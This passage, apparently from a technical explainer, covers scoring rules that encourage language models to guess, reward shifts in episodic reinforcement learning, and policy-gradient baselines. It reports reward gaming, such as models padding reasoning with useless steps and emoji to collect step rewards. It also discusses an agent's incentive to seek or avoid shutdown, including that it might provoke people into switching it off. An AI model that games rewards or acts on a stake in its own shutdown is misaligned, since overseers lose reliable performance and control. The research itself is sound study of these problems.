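| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance needed to answer | above 0% | above 50% | above 75% |

The zero in this scheme looks like a natural neutral point, but its position on the scale has no effect on the decision. If the scores for right, abstaining and wrong are $a$, $b$ and $z$, answering is better when

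$$p > \frac{b-z}{a-z}$$

Adding the same number to all three scores leaves both differences unchanged, so scores of 1, 0 and −3 set the same threshold as 4, 3 and 0. Dividing the latter by 4 gives 1, 0.75 and 0, which also set the same threshold. In each version, the score for abstaining is three quarters of the way from the score for a wrong answer to the score for a right one. Changing only the score for abstaining does change the threshold. For example, changing scores of 1, 0 and −1 to 1, 0.5 and −1 raises it from 50% to 75%.

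Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary grading encourages language models to invent facts. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else (the case $w = 0$), so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. In the tenth, WildBench, another language model grades answers out of ten, but the grading instructions could still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false statements. Developers use these scores to choose models and training methods, so over time they select for models that guess.

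A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. With no penalty for wrong answers ($w = 0$), o4-mini is ahead, but any penalty above about 0.08 puts GPT-5-mini ahead. With $w = 1$, both models score below zero, so a program that always said "I don't know" would beat them.

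Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They tested whether this would remove the incentive against a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four leading models they tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, which fell from 71% to 61%. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.) But stating the scoring was not enough by itself, because without the safeguard all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

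Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce false answers, but argues that they would ruin the experience of using a chatbot. This objection applies to setting a high threshold everywhere, and a developer could set a low one for casual questions. A harder problem, which Kalai and colleagues raise themselves, is that users rarely say how sure they want the model to be. In everyday use, the model has to judge the stakes from the question, and a test with stated penalties doesn't measure that ability.

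Grading is only part of the cause of false answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concedes that evaluations do not directly produce them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also points to human raters' preference for answers that agree with them. It cites a proof that no language model can match the truth on all inputs. The proof does not rule out a model that makes no false statements, since a model could always abstain, though it would then be useless.

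### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports a net score in which abstaining carries no penalty and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones, as with $w = 1$. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. In late 2026 the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Artificial Analysis reported much higher rates for other leading models that autumn, with 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

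The choice of $w$ decides which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, which implies it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable would lead by 68 to 59 with no penalty, and Carbon would lead by about 45 to 2 with a penalty of 3.

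A model can have a high hallucination rate without guessing recklessly. If it has an 80% chance of being right on every question, it should answer them all when $w = 1$. It will then get a fifth of them wrong and abstain on none, so its hallucination rate will be 100%.

### Training with three-valued rewards

Developers can also use these scores as rewards in training. *TruthRL* (2025) compared rewards of 1, 0 and −1 with the ordinary two-valued reward, using GRPO, which subtracts each group's mean reward. With two values, abstention soon fell to nearly zero. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, all score 0 and the model learns nothing from it. If the group also contains a right answer, the abstentions are below the mean and become less likely. Two-valued rewards can therefore reduce abstention but never increase it. With three values, an abstention is above the mean whenever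 the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, which matches the 50% threshold. TruthRL's model trained with these rewards continued to abstain on a meaningful share of questions.

Training can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 can lead to "abstention collapse", and finds that groups made up only of wrong answers and abstentions dominate what the model learns about abstaining. Once a model almost always abstains, it is unlikely to recover. If it abstains 99% of the time, 92% of groups of eight consist entirely of abstentions. The rewards in these groups are identical and produce no update, even on questions that the model would get right. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and calls it a "dynamical caveat" to the proposal to penalise errors. The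 best policy under these rewards still answers whenever its chance of being right exceeds the threshold, but training may never reach that policy.

One response is to vary the reward for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) sets it at +1 when all the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. The threshold stays at 50%, because abstaining earns a positive reward exactly when answering has a negative expected one, although the paper presents the method as an improvement on a fixed 50% threshold. If the reward changes linearly between those points, the gap in expected reward between the better and worse choices doubles, which may help the model learn the distinction faster.

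Changing the reward for abstaining by a fixed amount moves the threshold for answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing this reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

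*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each fixed penalty still trains a model for only one threshold. An earlier method, Reinforced Hesitation, trained a separate model for every penalty. Alternatively, the model can always answer and state its confidence, and be rewarded both for being right and for stating a confidence close to its actual success rate. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* favours this kind of repair if the reward for being right has the larger weight. The developer can then choose $w$ after training and withhold any answer whose stated confidence is below $w/(1+w)$.

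## Adding a constant to every reward when an episode can end early

When a model gives one answer and receives one score, adding the same number to every possible score never changes which answer is best. Many systems receive a reward at every step instead, and some of their tasks stop early, for example when a robot falls over or reaches its goal. One run from start to stop is an episode. If we add $c$ to the reward at each step, an episode of $T$ steps gains $cT$ in total. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, it gains

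$$c + \gamma c + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}c = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

If every episode has the same length $T$, adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. But the agent (the system that chooses the actions) can often influence $T$. A positive $c$ then rewards it for prolonging the episode, and a negative $c$ penalizes it for doing so.

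### When delay becomes profitable

Suppose an agent gets −1 per step and an extra 10 for reaching a goal, with no discounting and a limit of 20 steps. It can go straight to the goal in 5 steps, wander until time runs out, or reach the goal on the last step.

| Added to each reward | Goal in 5 steps | Wandering for 20 steps | Goal on step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −20 | −10 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
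| 5/3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 23.3 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 30 |

Wandering earns more than the direct route when $c$ exceeds 5/3, but the problem starts at a lower value. At $c = 1$ the agent gains nothing by reaching the goal sooner, and above 1 the best policy is to delay reaching it for as long as possible.

The shift matters because the end of an episode has an implicit reward of zero. Nobody writes this zero into the program, but rewards stop when the episode does, so the return counts everything afterwards as nothing. We can see the effect by rewriting the discounted gain:

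$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = \frac{c}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T\,\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term is the same for every episode. The second is a penalty of $c/(1-\gamma)$ when the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 to every reward has the same effect on the best policy as a penalty of 100 for finishing. If the agent also kept receiving $c$ at every step forever after the end, the penalty would disappear and the shift would not change the best policy.

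### Imitation with rewards of one sign

Some training methods produce rewards that are always positive or always negative, which has much the same effect as a large shift. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. A network called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a move came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent gets a higher reward for moves that look more like the expert's. Two common reward formulas are $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and $\log D$, which is never positive.

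Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that each formula favours certain tasks whatever the discriminator has learned. Positive rewards discourage the agent from ending the episode, while negative rewards encourage it to do so. Negative rewards therefore cannot imitate a survival bonus, a positive reward for every step that a robot stays upright.

Their smallest example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. Moves from 1 to 2 make up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so $D$ is 1/2 and the first formula gives a reward of 0.69. The move into the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the agent's, so $D$ is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The expert never moves from 2 to 1, so that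 move earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's route has a return of 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert's.

In another test, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output $D$ at 0.5, which gives the agent a reward of 0.69 per step whatever it does. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Without any demonstrations, the agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's moves directly. A good result on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned anything from the expert.

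An agent trained with positive rewards failed completely on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to touch a block quickly or push it next to another, even with 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues propose adding an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. Instead of treating the end as worth zero, they let the discriminator set this state's reward as it does for any other state. If the expert finishes quickly, the absorbing state looks like expert behaviour and gets a high reward. With this change, the agent quickly learned both tasks.

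A single absorbing state creates a new problem when an episode can end in either success or failure. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) tests this on five small grid worlds. Two end only at the goal, while the other three can also end in failure, when the agent opens the wrong door or touches lava. The paper compares the earlier methods with a "neutral" reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is positive when a move looks more like the expert's than the agent's and negative otherwise. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded.

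| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Find the red door | Red door, then blue | Avoid lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Always negative, $D$ fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

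With positive rewards, episodes always ran to the time limit. Jena and colleagues explain this with an idealised discriminator that gives $R$ for each expert move and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal earns $R$ by finishing. If it instead alternates forever between a wrong move and a right one, it earns $\gamma R/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is larger whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ exceeds 0.618 and about 50 times larger at $\gamma = 0.99$. If wrong moves earn $-R$ instead of 0, looping is never better than finishing.

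The advantage of the neutral reward over the negative one is modest. Each figure comes from 60 episodes, so the gap between 97% and 93% is about two episodes. The result for the absorbing-state method comes from Jena and colleagues' own version, which replaces the original off-policy training with on-policy training. None of the five tasks rewards survival. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that the same neutral formula, used in an earlier imitation method, causes a problem in tasks that do. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy moves, so nearly all rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode. The formula is neutral only once the discriminator can no longer tell the agent from the expert.

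### Death as a reward of zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found the same implicit zero in AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any computable environment, though no real computer could run it. In AIXI's model of the world, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it observes nothing and no longer acts. They proved that every policy then has the same value as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of 0.

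They analyzed a variant that knows the true environment from the start. If all rewards are zero or positive, this agent never takes an action that would certainly kill it at once, provided some available action has a value other than zero. If all rewards are negative and a certainly lethal action is available, it takes one. Subtracting a constant from every reward is enough to turn the first agent into the second. For example, shifting the reward range from 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

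When rewards have mixed signs, the agent prefers living on to death if the average reward $v$ it expects from living on is above zero, the reward it gets from death. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes that average to $v + c$. Suppose an agent expects an average of 0.8 in good circumstances and 0.3 in bad ones. After a shift of −0.5, it still avoids death in good circumstances but seeks it in bad ones. No constant makes the agent indifferent to being switched off in every situation, because a single $c$ can't cancel every value of $v$.

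Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard. An agent that seeks death would destroy itself once it became competent enough, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. Designers would not have to rely on forbidding a specific act, which the agent might find a way around. But Martin and colleagues concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end its existence is a hard design problem. An agent that gains by being switched off might also learn to provoke people into switching it off.

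The effect on an agent that has to learn its environment is less clear. AIXI can never observe its own death, so each dangerous step it survives makes a safe world look more likely. Along the path it follows, its estimate of the risk tends to zero, however large the true risk is. The reward given to death would therefore have little influence on its response to a danger it has survived many times. It may still believe that an untried action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

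Adding a constant to every reward no longer changes what the agent does if designers model death as an explicit state and add the constant to its reward too. They then have to choose how much being switched off is worth compared with carrying on. In imitation learning, they can learn the value of ending an episode from the expert's demonstrations, but they have no comparable record for shutdown.

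### Rewards that cancel over an episode

Developers often want to add rewards for progress, because an agent that receives nothing until it reaches a distant goal learns slowly. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing the best policy. The developer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

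$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states it, only additions of this form, apart from rescaling the original reward, are sure to preserve the best policies when we know nothing about the task's rewards and transitions.

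In the example above, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the goal, and let the agent start five steps away. Each step towards the goal now adds 1 to the reward and each step away subtracts 1, so going back and forth gains nothing. The direct route gains 5. An agent that is three steps from the goal when time runs out has gained only 2, but if we treat running out of time as an ending with a potential of zero, it also gains 5. The totals then change from 5 and −20 to 10 and −15, so they are still 25 points apart.

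Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, use this result to explain when a reward shift leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding $c$ to every reward is the same as giving every state the potential $c/(\gamma-1)$. Preserving the best policy also requires final states to have a potential of zero, so the developer must add $c/(1-\gamma)$ instead of $c$ on the last step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $c = 1$, every earlier step gets an extra 1 and the last step an extra 100.

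The shift then leaves the best policy unchanged, but it still affects training. In one test, Müller and Kudenko used the ideal potential, the true value of each state, to guide an agent across a 25-by-25 grid, so that every correct move gets a total reward of 0 and every mistake gets less than 0. The agent used Q-learning, which starts with a guess for the value of each action. It learned the route quickly when the initial guesses were 0, but had not settled on it after 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1. If the guesses are too high, the agent has to try every action before it can recognise the good ones, and if they are too low, it keeps repeating the first action it tried. Adding a constant to the potential can correct a poor initial guess, but it also creates a large reward or penalty on the last step, which can make the agent seek any ending or avoid all of them.

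Some researchers give up the guarantee deliberately. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves final states with non-zero potentials to have a stronger effect on learning speed. Others lose the guarantee by using rewards that do not cancel. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines reward functions that language models wrote for other agents and notes that a bonus at every step can favour long episodes. Giving the bonus only once, for reaching a milestone, keeps it from accumulating but can still change which route is best.

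### Tasks that never end

A continuing task has no final state, so a constant potential needs no correction, and adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy. Naik and colleagues used a queueing task to show that such a shift can still slow learning. At a discount factor of 0.99, the values that Q-learning had learned by the end of training were about 268 without reward centering and 0.4 with it. At 0.999, they were about 1,434 and 0.5. Wan and colleagues report that centering raised the reward rates of four algorithms on simulated robot tasks by averages of 9% to 158%.

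Centering requires an estimate of the average reward. A running average of the observed rewards is enough when training is on-policy, but in off-policy training it reflects the policy that collected the data, which may not be the policy of interest. In one of Naik and colleagues' experiments, the policy of interest had an average reward of 0.25, but the estimate settled near 0.5. An error of $k$ shifts every value by $k/(1-\gamma)$, which is 25 here if the discount factor is 0.99. They therefore estimate the average from the errors in the program's value predictions, corrected for the difference between the two policies. This estimate came much closer to the true average.

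"Reward Centering" warns against using its method, which subtracts the average reward from every reward, on tasks that end. If an agent gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal, the best policy is the one that reaches the goal fastest. Subtracting the average of −1 turns every reward into zero, so all policies become equally good.

### Rewards for each reasoning step

The same problem arises when developers reward each step of a language model's reasoning, because the model controls how many steps it writes. The rewards usually come from a process reward model, a network that scores whether each step is correct. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added such scores to a reward for correct final answers when training a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. Even useless steps received positive scores,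 so the model learned to write many of them, some only a single word or an emoji. One such answer received a return of 146.42. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 24.9% before training, 30.6% after training with only the final-answer reward, and 11.2% after one pass through the data with the step scores added.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. The first moves the zero by subtracting a threshold from every score, then replaces any positive result with 0. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.3 gets −0.5, so an extra step can never raise the total. The second rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, counting the last step's score as 0. These differences cancel, as potentials do, so the total for the whole answer is the first step's score, however many steps follow. Using both remedies prevented the damage,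 but accuracy reached 31.4%, only slightly better than training without step scores.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that summing step scores damaged a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training collapsed early, at update 25, and by update 80 the model's average over five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Summing rewarded planning steps, which scored well, more than steps that attempted a solution and might contain errors, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. Replacing the sum with the lowest score of any step raised the average to 49.3%, and adding correct final answers for a tenth of the problems raised it further, to 53.3%.

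They also produced the opposite bias by subtracting a baseline from every step's score. The baseline was the average step score in other answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers each have step scores that add up to 1, and the baseline is 0.2. After the subtraction, the total is 0.6 for an answer with two steps and 0 for an answer with five. The model learned to put its whole answer into one enormous step. Subtracting a baseline once from the total return, instead of from each step, avoids this penalty for extra steps.

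Even the lowest-score method eventually failed when the model had no correct answers to learn from. At about update 270, the model began to give empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Happy Birthday." Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which scores each step without information about whether another step follows. Taking the minimum probably contributes, since each further step can lower an answer's score but never raise it.

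In *ProRL* (2026), Hou, Mei and colleagues saw a small recommender system drift towards longer lists. The system suggests a series of items to lead a user gradually towards a target item. The researchers split the reward for a whole series into the amounts that each item added, and found that these amounts were positive on average. Within a few hundred updates, the system was giving all users nearly identical lists of the maximum length, ten items. They also proved that the probability of stopping falls steadily towards zero in a simplified model where every further item has a positive expected reward.

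Hou and colleagues subtract the average reward per item, so that a longer list gains nothing on average. This is the kind of centering that Naik and colleagues warn against, and it does change the objective, because it subtracts a fixed amount for each item. Hou and colleagues accept that the best lists may well be long. But they argue that making lists longer is the easiest way to raise the original reward during training, so the system does that before it has learned to choose good items, and then gets stuck. In their tests, removing this incentive gave better recommendations, so changing the objective seems to have been worthwhile.

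Averaging the step scores is a simpler way to remove the effect of a shift. If every score rises by $c$, the average also rises by $c$, no matter how many steps there are. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate computers, averages step scores so that an agent earns nothing extra merely for taking more steps.

Several other methods reward changes in a score, as potential-based shaping does. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer after each step. These estimates are never negative, so using them directly as rewards could not penalise a useless step. The method therefore rewards the change from one step to the next. Most changes are close to zero, which gives the model little to learn from, so the method also gives earlier steps some credit for a change that comes a few steps later.

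Rewards of this form preserve the best policy only if the potential is zero at the end. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) presents a proof that its bonus for good reasoning leaves the best policy unchanged. But the bonus starts at zero for the bare question and adds up over a whole answer to the quality score of the finished reasoning. That score differs between answers, so the bonus can change which answer is best. A developer may want this, but the bonus is then part of the goal and not just an aid to learning.

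The guarantee is also hard to keep exactly in practice. *TACO* (2026) rewards a language model when using a tool improves its provisional answer. The paper treats the shaping theorem as an argument that this reward is sound, not as a guarantee, partly because the training algorithm rescales rewards within each group of answers. *Length Value Model* (2026) uses a prediction of the remaining length as a potential, which gives the model information about length without directly penalising long answers. The prediction depends on the current policy, so the standard theorem no longer applies directly if developers update the prediction during training. A 2012 extension, described in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), covers potentials that change over time.

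The number of steps in a model's answers can change for reasons other than step rewards. In *ExpRL* (2026), many of a model's answers contained one marked step or none after training with process rewards. The number of steps stayed much more varied in a related model trained without cutting off long answers. The paper attributes this collapse mainly to the length limit, although the two runs also used different versions of the model.

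## Baselines subtracted from rewards when a model trains on its own samples

When a language model trains on answers it has just written, subtracting the same baseline from the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the average update, as in the earlier example with rewards of 11 and 10. Two baselines with equally noisy updates can still lead to different policies, although researchers long treated the choice of baseline as a way to make updates less noisy.

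### Why the average update stays the same

Suppose the baseline $b(s)$ may depend on the prompt $s$ but not on the answer $a$. Apart from the step size and a minus sign, it contributes this to the average update:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

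Subtracting a baseline $b(s)$ from the reward doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 and the gradient of their sum is therefore zero. The proof needs on-policy samples, so that the probability of sampling each answer cancels the same probability in the denominator of the log-probability's gradient. It also needs a baseline that is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so that $b(s)$ can move outside the sum.

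A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the same argument applies to each token. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *LE CRITIQUE* that the baseline may use any information that is independent of the next token, given the text so far. It can use a worked solution to the problem, or other answers to the same prompt and their rewards, but not the answer's own reward, which depends on the token.

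They used this freedom to give hidden information to the critic, whose predictions serve as the baseline. In a Sudoku task, the critic received the solved grid, while the model in training received only the puzzle. Models trained with these better-informed critics earned higher rewards than models trained with ordinary critics in all four comparisons, with the largest gain on Sudoku. The extra information reached the model only through the baseline, so the gains must come from less noisy updates rather than a different average update.

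### The baseline with the least noise

Let $g$ stand for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. The variance of the update is, up to the step size,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\,\|g\|^2\big]-\big\|\mathbb{E}[(r-b)\,g]\big\|^2$$

The second term is the squared length of the average update, which does not depend on $b$. Setting the derivative of the first term to zero gives the minimum-variance baseline:

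$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|g\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|^2\big]}$$

This is a weighted average of the rewards, in which answers that move the parameters further count for more. It can be far from the ordinary average. For example, the model that chooses between answer A, with reward 1, and answer B, with reward 0, might already give A 90% of the time. The gradient is then 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B, so $b^*$ is 0.1, although the mean reward is 0.9. With a baseline of 0.1, the parameter rises by 0.09α after either answer, so the update has no noise. With a baseline of 0.9, it rises by 0.01α after A and by 0.81α after B. The average update is 0.09α in both cases.

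Measuring $\|g\|$ separately for every answer takes too much computation with a language model. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that $\|g\|^2$ is proportional to the answer's length, so $b^*$ becomes an average reward weighted by length. If two of eight answers are right and the wrong ones are twice as long, the baseline is 0.14 instead of the unweighted average of 0.25.

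On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, models trained with the length-weighted baseline and with GRPO both got about 50% of single answers right. The share of problems with at least one right answer in 16 attempts, known as pass@16, was 85.3% with the length-weighted baseline and 81.3% with GRPO, a gap of about one problem. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the new method does not, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the baseline.

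### Equal noise, different outcomes

The variance grows with the square of the baseline's distance from $b^*$, so baselines half a unit above and half a unit below $b^*$ produce the same amount of noise. Chung and colleagues used this symmetry to separate the effect of noise from other effects. They gave a model three answers with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and trained it with the natural policy gradient, which divides each step by the probability of the answer the model gave. The starting policy gave the best answer a probability of 0.6%, the middle one 12% and the worst 88%.

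The experiment included 15 training runs with each baseline. With the higher baseline, every run reached the best answer. With the lower one, the policy quickly settled on a single answer, which in some runs was the middle one. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also ended on the middle answer. Using the current policy's mean reward as the baseline, which is noisier, led to the best answer every time, though sometimes slowly.

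The sign of $r-b$ explains the difference. Suppose training has reached a policy that gives the middle answer 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. For the natural gradient, the minimum-variance baseline is an average of the rewards, each weighted by one over the probability of its answer. Here that baseline is 0.51.

| Baseline | Value | Middle answer's reward minus the baseline |
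|---|---|---|
| Half a unit below the minimum-variance one | 0.01 | +0.69 |
| Minimum-variance | 0.51 | +0.19 |
| Mean reward of the current policy | 0.68 | +0.02 |
| Fixed value between the two best rewards | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| Half a unit above the minimum-variance one | 1.01 | −0.31 |

Chung and colleagues call an update committal if it makes the model more likely to repeat the answer it has just given, whether or not a better one exists. A low baseline makes most updates committal, because almost every reward is above it. The model then settles on whatever it happened to sample early. A high baseline makes most updates non-committal, so the model becomes less likely to repeat its recent answers and samples others. This slows training but makes the model less likely to get stuck on its early answers.

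They proved that, for a problem like this one, the minimum-variance baseline leads to a worse answer with positive probability, while a noisier baseline leads to the best answer with certainty. The noisier baseline lies between the two highest rewards, as in the fourth row of the table. Only the best answer then has a reward above the baseline, so every update raises its probability relative to the others. A developer would have to know the two highest rewards to choose such a baseline.

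With only two answers, worth 1 and 0, training reaches the better answer if it uses the minimum-variance baseline or any baseline less than one unit from it. If the baseline is more than one unit below the minimum-variance baseline, training can settle permanently on the worse answer. The fixed baseline of −1, which trapped up to 22% of runs in the earlier example, is always that far below.

The same pattern appeared in a multi-step task in which an agent moved through four rooms. Two nearby rooms contained goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest room contained a goal worth 1. With a baseline one unit below the minimum-variance baseline, the agent got stuck on a route that reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, it collected more reward but did not settle fully on the best route.

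These failures are partly due to the natural gradient's very large steps after rare answers. The plain policy gradient takes smaller steps as the policy becomes one-sided, so it eventually finds the better answer in the two-answer problem. Developers of language models do not normally use the natural gradient, so the theorems don't apply directly to their models. They do use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, and committal updates can occur in language models too.

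In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) proved that the natural policy gradient with the mean reward as its baseline reaches the best answer with probability 1, and that the expected shortfall in reward after $t$ updates shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive. Reduced variance can't explain the result, because the variance is unbounded with or without the baseline.

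Suppose a model chooses between two answers with rewards of 2 and 1, and unlucky sampling has led it to give the worse one 99% of the time. Without a baseline, each sample of the worse answer gets a weight of +1, which makes that answer even more likely. Subtracting the mean reward, now 1.01, changes the weight to −0.01. As any one answer becomes dominant, the mean reward approaches that answer's reward, so the weight on its samples approaches zero.

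Mei and colleagues show that with a baseline, the probability of the best answer falls no faster than $1/t$. Since $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$ grows without limit, the model will keep trying the best answer. Without a baseline, that probability can fall exponentially, and the model may never try the best answer again. The proof assumes that the training program knows the exact mean reward of the current policy. If rewards are noisy, it also uses a step size that depends on quantities a real program could only estimate.

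### Comparing answers within a group

A program can estimate the mean reward by sampling several answers to the same prompt. GRPO averages all $K$ rewards in the group. For each answer, RLOO, a leave-one-out method, averages only the other $K-1$ rewards, so that no answer affects its own baseline.

Suppose two of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The group mean is 0.25, so the advantage (reward minus baseline) is +0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. RLOO instead uses the mean reward of the other seven answers as the baseline. For a right answer, one of the other seven is right, so the baseline is 1/7 and the advantage is +0.857. For a wrong answer, the baseline is 2/7 and the advantage is −0.286. Each group-mean advantage is exactly 7/8 of the leave-one-out advantage.

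This holds for any rewards. If $b_i$ is the leave-one-out baseline of answer $i$, the group mean is $\bar R = \frac{1}{K}\big(R_i+(K-1)\,b_i\big)$, and therefore

$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{K-1}{K}\,\big(R_i-b_i\big)$$

The group mean breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the answer, but this only shrinks every update by the same factor. With groups of eight answers, a developer could undo the shrinkage by raising the step size by a seventh, and with Adam it hardly matters.

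The original GRPO then divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dr. GRPO, a later variant, skips this division.

| Right answers out of 8 | Dr. GRPO: right, wrong | RLOO: right, wrong | GRPO: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.88, −0.13 | +1.00, −0.14 | +2.65, −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75, −0.25 | +0.86, −0.29 | +1.73, −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.50, −0.50 | +0.57, −0.57 | +1.00, −1.00 |
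| 7 | +0.13, −0.88 | +0.14, −1.00 | +0.38, −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

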